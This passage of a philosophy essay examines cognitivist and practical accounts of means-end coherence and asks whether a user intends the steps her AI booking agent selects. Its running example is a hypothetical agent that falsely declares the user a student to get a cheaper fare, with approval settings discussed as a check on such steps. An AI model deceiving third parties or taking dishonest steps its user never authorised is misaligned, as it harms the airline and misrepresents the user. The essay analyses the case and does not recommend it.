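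Harman replies to cases like the rescue that the person intends only to *try*, and she does believe that she will try. Brunero argues that this reply keeps the belief premise true but makes it useless. Suppose a man intends to lift a heavy log off his porch and isn't sure that he can. He believes that he will lift it only if he intends to bend his knees, but he doesn't intend to bend them. He is plainly incoherent. Yet if he intends only to try, he isn't neglecting anything, since he can try with straight legs, as he did last time when he failed. Similarly, a rescuer who believed that she would succeed only with a rope could leave it at home and still carry out an intention to try.

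Harman's reply also doesn't fit the bookstore case well. Richard Holton points out that getting into the shop would be easy, since it isn't under siege. *Why Cognitivism?* adds that if the man might forget to stop, he might also fail to try to stop. So even if he intended only to try, he wouldn't have the belief that Harman's reply requires.

David Velleman, another leading cognitivist, suggests that "intend" is ambiguous. Sometimes it describes a plan, whose outcome the person treats as settled, and sometimes only a goal, whose outcome is still open. The belief premise would then be true only of plans. Brunero replies that the man with the log is incoherent whether we call his aim a plan or a goal, so the requirement must cover goals as well.

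This is awkward for the earlier suggestion that the woman who won't steal her neighbour's car is exempt from the requirement because being on time is merely her goal. If the requirement applies to goals too, something else must explain why she isn't incoherent. Perhaps she just has a good reason to refuse the means, while the man has no reason not to bend his knees. But then whether someone is incoherent depends partly on their reasons, which Broome's formula doesn't include.

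### Arguments for the belief premise

Velleman argues that without the belief premise we couldn't explain why means-end coherence is a requirement. Suppose he intends to fly to Chicago next Tuesday, knowing that he often forgets to take trips he has planned. If he doesn't believe that he will go, why should he be obliged to buy a ticket he may never use? Brunero answers that he isn't obliged to. On the wide-scope reading, he can buy the ticket or call off the trip, and calling it off may be sensible given how forgetful he is. But it would still be incoherent for him to intend to go, believe that this requires intending to buy a ticket, and not intend to buy one.

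Velleman also asks why anyone should plan around his being in Chicago if he doesn't believe it himself. But people often plan around something without assuming it will happen. Brunero imagines a basketball player who intends to make a shot and a teammate who, seeing this, moves into position for the rebound. That would be pointless if the teammate assumed the shot would go in. Velleman's friends can likewise make tentative plans based on how likely he is to turn up.

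A third argument concerns consistency. Velleman asks why, if he needn't believe that he will be in Chicago on Tuesday evening, he shouldn't also make a dinner reservation near home that he couldn't keep if he went. Having a backup plan is fine, but Brunero shows that intending two incompatible things can be irrational even if intention involves much less than a belief in success. A farmer grows five kinds of fruit and brings four of them, chosen at random, to market each day, so each kind has an 80% chance of being there. Suppose that intending to buy apples involves only thinking it more likely than not that you will. You could then intend to buy apples, and likewise each of the other fruits. But you would clearly be irrational to intend to buy all five, knowing that the farmer would bring only four.

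Setiya thinks the most powerful argument comes from how people talk. Someone who intends to go for a walk says "I'm going for a walk", which sounds like a statement of fact. It would be very odd to add "but I don't believe that I will". The natural explanation is that anyone who intends to do something also believes that they will do it.

*Why Cognitivism?* disputes this in two ways. First, people use the same words to express other attitudes. A nervous student says "I'm going to pass the exam" in hope, and a five-year-old says "I am going to be prime minister". Second, a speaker may suggest that she believes something without having to believe it. If so, she should be able to cancel the suggestion, and a climber can do this by saying that she intends to scale a mountain but suspects she might not make it. She has to say "I intend to" instead of "I'm going to", which gives cognitivists some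 support, but it would be surprising if her choice of words decided whether she had the intention.

### Wallace's weaker version

In *Normativity, Commitment, and Instrumental Reason* (2001), R. Jay Wallace tries to explain the requirement without assuming that people who intend an end believe they will achieve it. He observes that nobody has to take the necessary means to something they merely happen to desire. On his account, a person who intends an end believes that achieving it is *possible*. The man with the bicycle and the rescuer both believe this about their ends.

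Suppose someone intends to go to New York, thinks that she can go only if she intends to buy a ticket, and doesn't intend to buy one. If she is minimally self-aware, she has three beliefs:

1. It is possible for me to go to New York.
2. It is possible for me to go to New York only if I intend to buy a ticket.
3. I don't intend to buy a ticket.

Wallace says that what is wrong with her is that these beliefs are inconsistent. His version avoids Setiya's gap because it doesn't require her to form a belief about having an intention. But it has a similar gap, because she might not notice that she *lacks* the intention, and then she wouldn't have the third belief. Wallace suggests that rationality requires people to be aware of such a lack in this context.

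Brunero has two further objections. First, someone might intend to go shopping this evening without knowing whether the only mall in town is open. She hasn't planned well, but she does seem to have the intention, even though she doesn't believe she can go.

The second objection is about what the traveller's second belief really says. She can still go to New York even though she doesn't yet intend to buy a ticket, because she could decide to buy one. What she can't do is go *without* intending to buy one. Write N for "I go to New York", T for "I intend to buy a ticket" and ◇ for "it is possible that". The two readings are:

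| | Wallace's reading | Brunero's reading |
|---|---|---|
| First belief | ◇N | ◇N |
| Second belief | ◇N → T | ¬◇(N ∧ ¬T) |
| Third belief | ¬T | ¬T |
| Consistent? | No | Yes |

Brunero compares this to the case of Hank, who isn't going to Tennessee. Hank can go to Nashville, but he can't go there without going to Tennessee. All three statements can be true together. I think this objection succeeds, because Wallace's reading implies that people can't travel until they decide to buy a ticket.

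Bratman adds that Wallace's premise can't explain why it is irrational to intend both to go to a game and not to go, since a person can consistently believe that each is possible.

### Brunero's version, and why he rejects it

Brunero then builds what he considers the best cognitivist account. It assumes only that if you intend to do something, you don't believe that you certainly won't do it. The traveller believes that she doesn't intend to buy a ticket, and that if she doesn't intend to buy one, she certainly won't get to New York. Closure, a rule about belief, requires her to conclude that she certainly won't get there. She violates that rule unless she draws the conclusion, in which case she no longer intends to go.

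Even this premise has critics. Elizabeth Anscombe described a prisoner who is as certain as possible that he will break down under torture, but is determined not to. Holton finds such cases convincing and thinks the prisoner is at worst irrational. Brunero discusses a similar example, in which a man hanging from a ledge is certain he will fall. He replies that the man may intend only to hold on as long as he can, which the man expects to do. It is also hard to see how an intention could guide someone's planning if he were certain no plan would work.

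The account has a more serious problem. When someone violates closure, she should use the evidence to decide which belief to change. The person outside the museum can't decide that it isn't Monday just because she wants to go in. The traveller has very good evidence that she doesn't intend to buy a ticket, since she need only reflect for a moment, and she has no doubt that she needs one. The account therefore implies that she should conclude that she certainly won't go, and that she should nearly always respond to her incoherence by giving up the trip. This is wrong, because she could just as reasonably decide to buy a ticket, and if either response seems more natural, it is that one.

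Velleman thinks people can form beliefs about their own future actions before they have evidence for them. Once you have decided to take a walk, you know about the decision and tend to act on it, so your belief that you will take a walk becomes justified. If he is right, the traveller could similarly conclude, before she has evidence, that she will buy a ticket, and so make that belief reasonable.

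This makes both responses available, but it doesn't help her choose between them. The evidence can't settle the question before she decides, because it will support whichever conclusion she reaches. She has to ask whether New York is worth the fare, which is a question about what to do. A cognitivist who accepts this can still say that her beliefs were incoherent, but will find it harder to say that her incoherence was *only* a problem with her beliefs, since she can't work out how to fix it by thinking about what to believe.

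Brunero also complains that cognitivism explains too little. No one has given a cognitivist explanation of what is wrong with believing that you ought to do something and not intending to do it. He adds that practical rationality may also apply to means that aren't necessary, which the requirement doesn't cover.

Cognitivists may have an answer to the second complaint, because they can explain what is wrong with the man dithering in his hotel lobby. He believes that he will fly home. When he has no time left, he also believes that he will fly home only if he now intends to take the cab or now intends to take the bus. By closure, he should believe that he intends one or the other, but he knows that he intends neither.

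### Bratman's practical alternative

Bratman thinks the demand for coherence comes from the role intentions play in planning. Intending an end commits a person in practice to working out how to reach it. In later work he suggests that intentions *aim* at coordinated control of action that achieves what the person intends, much as some philosophers say beliefs aim at truth. If an intention for an end never leads to intentions for the necessary means, it can't give her that control.

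Bratman remarks that we are not gods, who could simply will a result. The swimmer's intention to race isn't enough to put him on the starting block. He will get there only by taking steps, and some of those steps won't happen unless he intends them.

This explanation handles the cases that are hardest for cognitivists. The man with the bicycle may doubt that he will stop at the bookstore, but because he intends to, he still has to work out how to get there, and he needs to intend to turn left at the right street. The rescuer needs her rope however uncertain she is. If the swimmer wrongly believes that he intends to register, he still has no intention that would get him registered. Bratman can allow the traveller either to buy a ticket or to give up her trip, because neither leaves her with an end she has no way of pursuing.

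Lillehammer's *Practical Knowledge*, a review of Setiya's 2017 essay collection of the same name, shows how much cognitivists have to deny. Lillehammer imagines intending to put the washing liquid by the washing machine but repeatedly putting it in the fridge. On Setiya's view, any irrationality here lies in a set of beliefs, for example in failing to work out what putting the liquid by the machine requires. It has nothing essentially to do with failing to form and carry out the further intentions, which most people would call the mistake.

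One difficulty for Bratman's view is that a poisoner's intention also aims at control, and it isn't obvious why that should give the poisoner any reason to be coherent. Bratman appeals to self-governance to supply the reason, but that appeal has the problems described earlier.

Cognitivists hoped to avoid this difficulty by relying on rules about belief that they thought everyone accepted, but philosophers disagree about the authority of those rules too. Raz thinks a person can be right to keep inconsistent beliefs, as with the paradox of the heap, and Kolodny's error theory applies to coherence among beliefs as well. If there is no good reason always to have coherent beliefs, deriving means-end coherence from coherent belief won't give us a reason to be means-end coherent either.

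### Later versions of cognitivism

Some philosophers have tried to repair the belief premise. In 2009 Broome proposed that if you *believe* you intend to do something, you believe that you will do it. The shopper who has forgotten that she chose Thursday is not a counterexample to this version, because she doesn't believe that she intends to go then. But it doesn't cover intentions that people don't know they have, as Bratman pointed out, and means-end coherence applies to those too. The man with the bicycle is still a counterexample, since he knows what he intends. By 2013 Broome was arguing against cognitivist explanations of coherence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Archer (2018) among more recent philosophers who develop cognitivism with the original premise or a variant of it.

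Setiya himself has weakened the premise. According to *Why Cognitivism?*, by 2008 he held that someone who intends to do something believes she will do it, is more confident of it than she would otherwise be, or believes she is taking some means towards it. Lillehammer describes the view in the 2017 collection as requiring at least some degree of confidence in success, which the rescuer has.

Closure is a rule about belief, so it doesn't apply directly to someone who is merely fairly confident, but a rule about probabilities can replace it. Suppose the rescuer is 60% confident that she will succeed, and certain that she will succeed only if she intends to bring a rope. Success can't be more likely than something it depends on:

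**Pr(success) ≤ Pr(I intend to bring a rope)**

So she should be at least 60% confident that she intends to bring the rope. If she is sure that she doesn't, her levels of confidence don't fit together. This is an improvement, because a version of the derivation now works for people who are unsure of success. But it still concerns only how confident she is that she has the intention, so it doesn't close Setiya's gap. Her evidence will also still support giving up hope of the rescue, when she could just pack the rope.

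Clark, in *Intentions, Intending, and Belief*, argues that intending to do something entails believing that you will do it, although the belief is not part of the intention. This view keeps step 2 of the derivation but makes the gap harder to close, because Setiya can no longer say that a person who is wrong about her intention is wrong about one of her own beliefs.

*Radical Cognitivism about Practical Reason* defends a much bolder view, on which every motivational state is a belief of some kind and all practical norms are norms for belief. That would answer the complaint that cognitivism explains too little. But it also has to treat desires as beliefs, and most people who want a cigarette, for example, don't seem to be predicting anything.

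Cognitivism still has defenders, and its critics haven't refuted the claim that intention involves some sort of belief. *Why Cognitivism?* recommends suspending judgment about that claim until someone finds better arguments for it. The attempt to derive means-end coherence from the claim is weaker, because even if the claim is true, nobody has convincingly explained how a rule about belief could require a person to *intend* the means. This matters for delegated steps because people can expect a step without intending it. Bratman's explanation avoids this problem because it starts from intention.

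## Does the requirement cover means that an AI agent selects?

Ana's trip to Lisbon never depended on the false claim that she was a student, so an argument that the claim was hers needs something broader than a rule about necessary means. Bratman's account of partial plans is the natural candidate. In *Rational Planning Agency* (2017), he writes that norms of rationality guide the thinking that such plans prompt. According to a review of his essays, *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he holds that people who dismiss the demand to fill in their partial plans show that they are bad at reasoning about what to do.

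An argument that the lie is Ana's could go like this:

1. Ana's instruction sets out a partial plan, to be in Lisbon by 18:00 on Tuesday for under €400.
2. Rationality demands that she fill this plan in.
3. The agent fills it in for her, because she asked it to.
4. If someone does for you, at your request, what you would otherwise have had to do, it counts as yours.
5. So the finished plan is Ana's, including the false declaration.

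The third step fits how designers of these systems describe delegation. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) notes that someone can delegate a coarse objective that the recipient may have to break down further, and can leave the recipient free to choose the sub-tasks. The fourth step has some everyday support. If Ana asks her sister to pay a parking fine and the sister pays it, Ana has done what she had to do. The argument also explains why Ana can stop thinking about flights once she has instructed the agent. If the agent's planning did nothing for her plan, she would be as badly placed as the man dithering in his hotel lobby.

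Bratman, Broome, Kolodny and Setiya were writing about people, so we can only infer what their views imply for Ana and her agent. Broome's requirement is a useful starting point because its conditions are the most exact.

### Five versions of the trip

Broome's requirement applies to a means only if the person believes that her end depends on that means, and that the means depends on her intending it. The table gives five versions of Ana's situation, each slightly different from the last. In the first two, the honest routes are still available. In the other three, the flight via Madrid and the coach and train have sold out, so the student fare is the only way to reach Lisbon on time for under €400.

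| Version | Does she believe the trip depends on the lie? | Does she believe the lie depends on her intending it? | What fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| She knows nothing about the lie | No | No | Belief |
| She expects the lie and says nothing | No | No | Necessity and the up-to-you clause |
| The lie is the only way, but she doesn't know that | No | No | Belief |
| She knows it is the only way, and the agent will go ahead regardless | Yes | No | The up-to-you clause |
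| She knows it is the only way, and the agent stops and asks her | Yes | Yes | Nothing |

In the first version, the original story, Ana has no beliefs about the declaration. The requirement concerns how her attitudes fit together, and she has no attitude here that could clash with her intention to travel.

In the second case, the agent has claimed discounts for her before and she expects it to do so again. She knows she could travel honestly via Madrid, so she doesn't think the trip depends on the lie. She might think it did if she believed the agent would give up after trying one fare. Even then, she wouldn't have to intend the lie, because she believes the agent will tell it anyway. Her silence may deserve criticism, but her intentions and beliefs are coherent.

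In the third version the lie really is necessary, but Ana is still exempt because she doesn't know that it is. Raz sometimes stated the requirement in terms of what actually is the means to a person's end, and Broome corrected him. Someone can intend an end, fail to take the means and be entirely rational, because she may neither believe that it is the means nor have any evidence that it is. If Ana does have evidence, such as an unopened email from the agent listing the sold-out routes, she may be careless, but the attitudes she actually has still don't conflict.

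In the fourth, she has read the email. She now believes that she will get to Lisbon for under €400 only if the agent lies, and that the agent is about to lie whatever she intends. Her case is like that of the traveller and the donkey. Núñez explains why a belief like Ana's puts no pressure on her to intend the lie. She believes that the trip depends on the lie, but not that it depends on her *intending* the lie, since she expects the agent to lie either way.

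Ana could presumably prevent the lie by calling the agent off, but that doesn't make the lie depend on her intending it. Similarly, the traveller to Venice could wear earplugs and sleep through the donkey's braying, but she still doesn't have to intend to be awake at six.

### What Ana still has to intend

Ana can't delegate everything. Suppose she is in meetings until Monday night, so only the agent can book in time. It can't start without an instruction or pay without access to her card. She believes she won't instruct it or grant access unless she intends to, so she must intend to do both or else change her plans. If she could just as easily book the trip herself, she wouldn't need to use the agent and would only have to settle on one of the two ways.

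Brunero gives a similar example. A teacher intends to grade fairly, and believes he will do so only if he hides the students' names and hurts some students' feelings. He has to intend to hide the names, but not to hurt anyone's feelings. Similarly, Ana has to intend the instruction but not the lie. However, the lie is a means to the cheap ticket, while the hurt feelings are a side effect of fair grading. Ana doesn't have to intend the lie because it will happen without her intending it.

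An agent can also choose steps and leave them for the user to carry out. Tomašev and colleagues count AI agents delegating to people as one of the basic forms of delegation. If Ana's agent had booked a flight via Madrid that left at 6:40, she would have had to get herself to the airport, even though she didn't choose the flight. Once she knew about it and had no other way of getting to Lisbon, she would have believed that her trip depended on her being at the gate, and that she wouldn't be there unless she intended to be. The requirement therefore covers some of the means that an AI agent selects, namely those that still need an intention from the user.

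This could happen to Ana even in the original story. Suppose the airline checks student cards at the gate, and it is too late to take another route. She believes that she will board only if she poses as a student, and she won't do that by accident. Although she had no part in choosing the first lie, she must now intend to deceive the airline herself, in person, or give up the trip as planned. She could have avoided this second lie on Monday, but the agent's earlier choice has made it necessary.

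### When the agent stops and asks

In the fifth version, the agent tells Ana that it can book the student fare by telling the airline she is a student, and that it won't do so unless she agrees. She now believes that her plan depends on the declaration and that the agent will make it only if she agrees. Delegation had removed the declaration's dependence on her, and requiring her approval restores it. The November demonstration described earlier had such an approval step.

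At a minimum, Ana must intend to approve the declaration, because approving is something she does and it won't happen by itself. It is less clear whether she must also intend *that the agent make the declaration*. The letters in Broome's formula stand for whole propositions. In his own example, the means is that the Queen is awake at six, so the means can also be that the agent tells the airline that Ana is a student. Some philosophers think a person can intend only her own actions, and on their view Ana would intend only to approve the declaration.

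The difference is small here because approving serves no other purpose for Ana. The extra push in the trolley case likewise serves no other purpose, and Kamm accepts that someone who gives the push intends the hit.

A bundled approval complicates this. Suppose one tap approves both the student fare and a hotel, and Ana will tap anyway to book the hotel. She believes the declaration will happen as a side effect of booking the hotel. By the same reasoning as in the case of the doctor with no spare beds, Ana has to intend the tap but doesn't have to intend the lie.

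What coherence requires of Ana also depends on the wording of the request. If it lists only the flight and the price, she approves a booking and has no belief about any declaration. Coherence then requires her to intend to approve the booking, if she thinks her trip depends on it, but not to intend a lie that she doesn't know about.

When the request is clear and separate, she can be coherent in several ways. She can approve it, stay at home, or pay €430 for the ordinary fare, which means giving up her €400 limit and adopting a slightly different end. She can also stop believing that the lie is the only way, though she would need evidence for that, perhaps from asking the agent to look for another coach.

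If Ana also intends to deal honestly with the airline, she has fewer options. She believes that if she intends to approve the lie, she will approve it and so fail to deal honestly. Even Núñez's weaker consistency rule therefore forbids her to intend both. She has to give up either her honesty on this occasion or the cheap trip, and €30 seems a modest price for staying honest.

She would be incoherent if she still intended to be in Lisbon for under €400, believed that this depended on her answer, and left the request unanswered. She deserves some time to think, as the swimmer did when he learned about registration, but not so much that the fare expires.

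If the honest routes are still available when the agent asks, the trip doesn't depend on the lie, so Ana can refuse without giving up anything. The agent then has to book another route, or she has to choose one.

### Broome, Kolodny and Setiya

On Broome's account, the requirement applies to the agent's declaration only when the agent needs Ana's approval. Even then, it doesn't follow that she has a reason to approve. Suppose she has a reason to be coherent. Leaving her other options aside, this is a reason either to approve the lie or to raise her price limit. Raz argued that such a reason would give her a reason to do each, and he seems to rely on his Facilitative Principle. Broome replies that the principle gives someone a reason to carry out *any one* of the plans that would help, not a reason to carry out each of them. It also covers only undefeated reasons. So Ana could have a reason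 to raise her limit and no reason to approve the lie.

Raz also said that taking the means would be intelligible, and it would be easy to understand why Ana approved. But as Broome points out, we can understand people who act on reasons they only think they have.

Kolodny doubts that anyone has a reason to be coherent as such, so he would look at what Ana thinks she ought to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an approach of this kind with two rules. Someone who is incoherent ought to form a view about which of her attitudes to change, and rationality then requires her to do what she believes her reasons require. If Ana dithers over the agent's request and then decides that she ought to pay the extra €30, she would be irrational to approve the lie instead. Approving it would make her intentions equally coherent, but it would go against her judgment.

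On this approach, she can also be at fault when the agent is going to lie regardless. If she believes she ought to call it off and does nothing, she is irrational on most views. But that doesn't make the lie a means she had to intend, because the step she neglects would have stopped the plan.

Suppose someone told Ana that by wanting to go to Lisbon, she had committed herself to whatever means the agent used to get her there. Kolodny's transparency account would explain why this might not move her. On this account, such remarks seem forceful only to people who believe they have the reasons the remarks attribute to them, and Ana doesn't believe she had decisive reason to lie to an airline.

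Setiya's requirement is stricter than Broome's about whose action the means can be. The version in *Why Cognitivism?* applies to someone who thinks she won't do one thing, V, without doing another, M, because of her present intention to do M. Both V and M are things she does herself. Ana doesn't make the declaration, so it can't be M, although approving the declaration can. In the approval case, Setiya's requirement therefore demands only an intention to approve. The "because" condition also rules out the declaration in the first four versions, where it happens because the agent settled on the student fare and not because of any intention of Ana's to lie.

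Setiya's *explanation* of the requirement relies on closure, the rule that you should believe what follows from your beliefs. This rule covers beliefs about other agents' actions as well as your own. If Ana is sure that she will get her cheap trip, that there is no honest way to get it, and that her agent is honest, her beliefs are incoherent. If she is only 80% confident that she will get the trip, but still sure that there is no honest way to get it, she should be at least 80% confident of the lie.

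So at least one demand of rationality covers steps that an AI agent both selects and carries out. But this demand requires Ana only to expect the lie, which she does in the fourth version. Closure does not commit her to intending the lie just because she expects it.

### Does delegating fill in the plan?

The argument at the start of this section could still succeed even though Broome's requirement rarely applies. It depends on the broader demand that Ana settle on *some* sufficient means by the time her plan needs one, not on the lie being necessary.

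The broader demand doesn't pick out any particular means, however. Let ∃m stand for "there is some sufficient means m such that", and take it for granted that Ana keeps her end and that the time to decide has come. The demand has the first of these forms, and the argument needs something closer to the second:

> **R(∃m Im):** rationality requires that there be some sufficient means that Ana intends.
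>
> **∃m R(Im):** there is some sufficient means that rationality requires Ana to intend.

The second doesn't follow from the first. A rule that every team must name a captain doesn't make any particular player the captain. When the honest routes are available, the student fare is one of three ways to get Ana to Lisbon within her budget, and she could satisfy the demand by choosing either of the other two.

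A defender could reply that the demand doesn't have to specify the student fare in advance, because delegating is a way of filling in a plan. Here the agent happened to fill it in with the student fare.

This reply is half right. "Have the agent arrange it" is a good subplan. Once Ana has handed over the booking, she believes her plan requires nothing more of her for now, which satisfies Bratman's requirement. If the agent reports on Monday night that it has found nothing, she no longer believes this and has to start planning again.

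But if delegating fills in Ana's plan, it does so as soon as she gives the instruction, before the agent has looked at any fares. She has met the demand without any lie, so the demand can't be what makes the lie hers. The defender might say instead that her plan stays incomplete until someone has chosen a route. But if the demand applied to her at once, she would then be irrational to go into her meetings without picking a flight herself, which is absurd because the point of using an agent is that she doesn't have to pick one.

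*Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (2017) offers some support for this. It argues that rationality includes a norm to fill in the details of one's partial plans over time, and it describes this as a norm for reasoning. If so, the norm presumably concerns how Ana reasons between now and Tuesday, and she can comply by deciding to let the agent handle the booking. The search that led to the student fare wasn't part of her reasoning. Tomašev and colleagues also distinguish delegating a task from breaking it into parts, because delegation assigns authority and responsibility as well. By that distinction, Ana delegated the booking, and the agent did most of the work of breaking it into parts.

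The parking fine example supports the argument less than it first seemed to. Suppose Ana's sister paid the fine with stolen money. Ana no longer has to pay, so in that sense the payment counts as hers, but it doesn't follow that she intended a theft. People can meet a demand through somebody else without intending everything that person does to meet it.

Treating the agent's steps as part of Ana's plan also creates a problem with consistency. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Bratman also requires that a person be able to carry out all of her subsidiary plans together. Suppose Ana intends to deal honestly with the airline. If the agent's steps count when we ask whether her plan is complete, they should also count when we ask whether it is consistent. Her plans would then become inconsistent when the agent settled on the student fare, while she sat in a meeting and knew nothing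 about it. Nothing in her mind would have changed, and she couldn't discover the fault by reflecting on what she intends and believes. A defender could count the agent's steps for completeness and ignore them for consistency, but it is hard to see a reason for this except that it saves the argument.

Ana may have had a blanket intention that covered whatever the agent chose, but she could have had that intention without intending to lie. Similarly, a diner might intend to eat whatever the chef brings. If the chef brings horse meat and calls it beef, she eats horse without intending to. Ana's intention probably also has unstated limits, because few people who say "get me there for under €400" mean "by any method at all".

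### Could Ana and the agent be one planner?

A bolder defence is that Ana and the agent make up a single planning system rather than two planners, much as someone who relies heavily on a diary might regard it as part of how she plans. On this view, Ana supplies the ends, the agent supplies the means, and the resulting intentions are hers because the whole system serves her.

The idea that a user and an agent form a single planner isn't far-fetched. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, traces it to J. C. R. Licklider's vision of "man-computer symbiosis", in which person and machine are so tightly coupled that they form one problem-solving partnership. The paper is a theory of assistants that stay with a person all day, follow her work, messages and health, and decide for themselves when to step in. Assistants like these and their users are the most likely to form a single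 planner, if any do.

Yet Ferreira classifies even this arrangement as delegation. The assistant acts on behalf of a principal, under a mandate the principal can revoke. It never observes the principal's condition directly, so it has to estimate it. The mandate is also separate from ownership, so a customer might hold the mandate while a company runs the assistant and can shut it down.

These are one theorist's definitions and can't settle how many planners there are, but they draw attention to facts that count against the single-planner view. Ana can dismiss her agent but not her own ability to plan. Her intention to be honest would automatically filter her own options, but it can affect the agent's choice only if she states it or the agent infers it.

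A better-informed agent might keep track of all the user's standing intentions and treat them as limits on its own choices. She and the agent would then look more like a single planner. But that agent would have rejected the student fare, so there would have been no lie. The more closely an agent follows the user's intentions, the fewer steps it will take that she would have ruled out.

Even if Ana and the agent did form one planner, this wouldn't show that *Ana* intended the lie. Broome's formula begins "rationality requires of A", and A would now be the pair, so the pair would have to be coherent and would intend the declaration. But groups can intend things that some of their members don't. A university can intend to close its German department without its German lecturers intending it.

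### A requirement that depends on a setting

Much then depends on whether the agent stops to ask, which may be a default that the manufacturer set. Two people could give the same instruction and have the same beliefs about fares, and their agents could make the same false declaration to the same airline. Only the person whose agent asked before acting would have had to intend the lie or change her plans. It seems odd that what rationality requires of someone should depend on her software's settings.

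The setting might even vary. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to notice when a request breaks no explicit rule but is ambiguous enough that they should check with a person. They also recommend stricter controls on irreversible steps, such as executing a financial trade or sending an email. Ferreira wants assistants to choose among acting, asking, monitoring, waiting and deliberately holding back. With an agent designed this way, Ana might have to intend one false declaration but not the next.

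The oddity is clearest when an agent announces that it will make the declaration in ten minutes unless Ana objects. She has as much information and as much power to prevent the lie as she would with an approval screen. But the agent will go ahead even if she falls asleep, so the lie doesn't depend on her intending it, and the requirement doesn't apply.

I think we should accept this result, because the requirement has always depended on such facts. If the neighbour sells the donkey, the traveller to Venice has to intend to wake up at six, perhaps by setting an alarm. Nobody finds that arbitrary, because the sale changes what she has to do to catch her flight. An approval setting changes what Ana has to do in the same way. Means-end coherence concerns whether a person has left a gap in her plan that she believes only her own intention can fill, and a user whose agent will go ahead anyway has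 left no such gap. It would be arbitrary if the setting determined how wrong the lie was or who should answer for it, but those are separate questions.

Strictly, whether the requirement applies to a user depends on what she believes about the setting. If she wrongly thinks that her agent is waiting for her approval, she is under the requirement even if the agent is already buying the ticket. A user who has no idea whether the agent will ask isn't under the requirement yet, because she doesn't believe that the step depends on her.

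Users can't avoid the requirement just by turning approvals off. Suppose Ana knows that only the lie will get her to Lisbon for under €400, and that her agent will ask before telling it. She would rather not be asked, so she turns approvals off so that the agent will tell the lie. When she does this, she believes that the lie depends on her either approving it or turning approvals off, and that she will do neither unless she intends to. The broader demand requires her to settle on one of these or change her plans, and she settles on turning approvals off. An hour later, the lie no longer depends on anything she intends, so Broome's requirement no longer applies. But she has already acted on an intention to get the lie told. A user who turned approvals off a year ago to save time, without thinking about student fares, would have had no such intention.

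## Can a user intend what an AI agent does?

Means-end coherence rarely requires Ana to intend her agent's false declaration, but perhaps she could still intend it. Some philosophers would say she can't, because a person can intend only what she does herself, and the agent makes the declaration. If they are right, users never intend anything their agents do, no matter how much the users know about it.

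### Three proposed limits

Bratman names three limits that philosophers have placed on what a person can intend:

- **The own action condition:** she can intend only her own actions.
- **The control condition:** she can intend only what she believes she can control.
- **The settle condition:** she can intend only what she believes her intending it will settle.

Under the own action condition, Ana cannot intend the agent's declaration, whatever she knows or believes. The other two conditions depend on her beliefs. If the agent is waiting for her approval, she may well think that she controls the declaration and that her decision will settle whether the agent makes it.

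Annette Baier wrote that a person's intentions must concern "my own future actions". Ferrero (2013), in *Can I Only Intend My Own Actions?*, lists her with David Velleman and Frederick Stoutland as defenders of this "own action condition", which he rejects. Ordinary grammar seems to support the defenders. People usually say that they intend *to* do something, and the speaker is the one who will do it. If a parent says "I intend that the children be in bed by eight", defenders take this as short for "I intend to do what it takes to get them to bed by eight".

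The condition doesn't come simply from forgetting how much people do together. Stoutland (2008) complains that philosophers of social action concentrate on cases like painting a house, which people can also do separately, and credits Baier with documenting the field's individualist bias.

The condition might forbid intending that someone else do something, or it might forbid intending to perform that person's act oneself. Blomberg (2011), in *Socially Extended Intentions-in-Action*, points out that a host can intend that a guest leave before midnight, but can't intend to perform the guest's act of leaving. Bratman accepts both claims. Ana doesn't have to intend to perform the agent's act of telling, so the question is whether she can intend *that the agent tell the airline she is a student*.

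### Where an intention starts and what it is for

Ferrero thinks the own action condition confuses the source of an intention with its target. Anyone who carries out an intention has to start from herself, using her own abilities and what she knows about her situation, but it doesn't follow that her goal must be something she does.

Suppose someone intends to be at a party tonight and doesn't mind how she gets there. She would be happy for a friend to carry her there asleep. She will probably have to do something to get there, but her goal is only to be at the party. She may plan to drive, in which case driving is her expected route to the goal. Or she may want to show off her new car and have no interest in going otherwise, and then driving is part of the goal. With g for the goal and r for the plan, Ferrero distinguishes three forms of intention:

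| Form | What counts as success |
|---|---|
| I intend that g | Reaching the goal by any route |
| I intend that (by way of r) g | Reaching the goal, though she expects to do it by r |
| I intend that g-by-way-of-r | Reaching the goal by r and no other way |

Ferrero allows r to be another agent's action, so Ana's intention has the second form. She intends that she be in Lisbon by 18:00 on Tuesday by way of the agent's buying a ticket. If her sister bought her a ticket first, Ana would still get what she intended. The lie isn't part of r, because Ana's plan for the agent isn't that detailed. It would be part of her goal only in an unusual case, for example if she were a journalist who wanted to reach Lisbon on a falsely claimed fare to show how easy it is to deceive airlines.

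Kirk Ludwig defended a version of the own action condition in a 2016 book. He imagines a host who intends that Bud and Pearl sit next to each other at his party, but forgets to invite them. They hear about the party, come anyway and happen to sit together. The host has got what he wanted, but he hasn't carried out his intention, because he did nothing to bring it about. Ludwig concludes that intending that they sit together is intending to bring it about that they do.

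Núñez, who earlier proposed the weaker rule about conflicting intentions, has a good reply. The host's intention had no influence on what the host did, and that is enough to explain why he didn't carry it out. Suppose instead that the host expects Bud and Pearl to sit together as long as he doesn't invite Sally, so he decides not to invite her. His intention now guides him, even though he does nothing to bring Bud and Pearl together.

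Ferrero and Núñez also both use Harry Frankfurt's example of a driver whose car is coasting downhill. The driver is happy with its speed and direction, so he never touches the controls, but he would if the car drifted. He gets where he intends to go without intervening. A user watching an AI agent can be in the same position. If Ana watched her agent fill in the airline's form, ready to step in if it failed to tick the box marked "student", she could intend that it tick the box even if she never touched the keyboard.

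### Núñez on beer and marching orders

Núñez has a more direct argument, which starts from what intentions do. If a state of mind plays all the roles of an intention, he argues, then it is an intention, whatever its object. He says that he intends that he and his friends get together for beers on Friday, although they may have better things to do and he can't make them come. This sounds odd to many people, but nobody doubts that he can be disposed in three ways:

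1. He can treat the get-together as a settled goal, keep an eye on how the plans are going and adjust what he does.
2. He can rule out anything that would prevent it. One friend owes him money and would stay away if reminded, so he doesn't remind him.
3. He can work out what needs doing, such as sending emails or making calls, and do it.

These are the roles Bratman gives to intentions. All three are Núñez's own dispositions, but they serve a goal that includes what his friends do.

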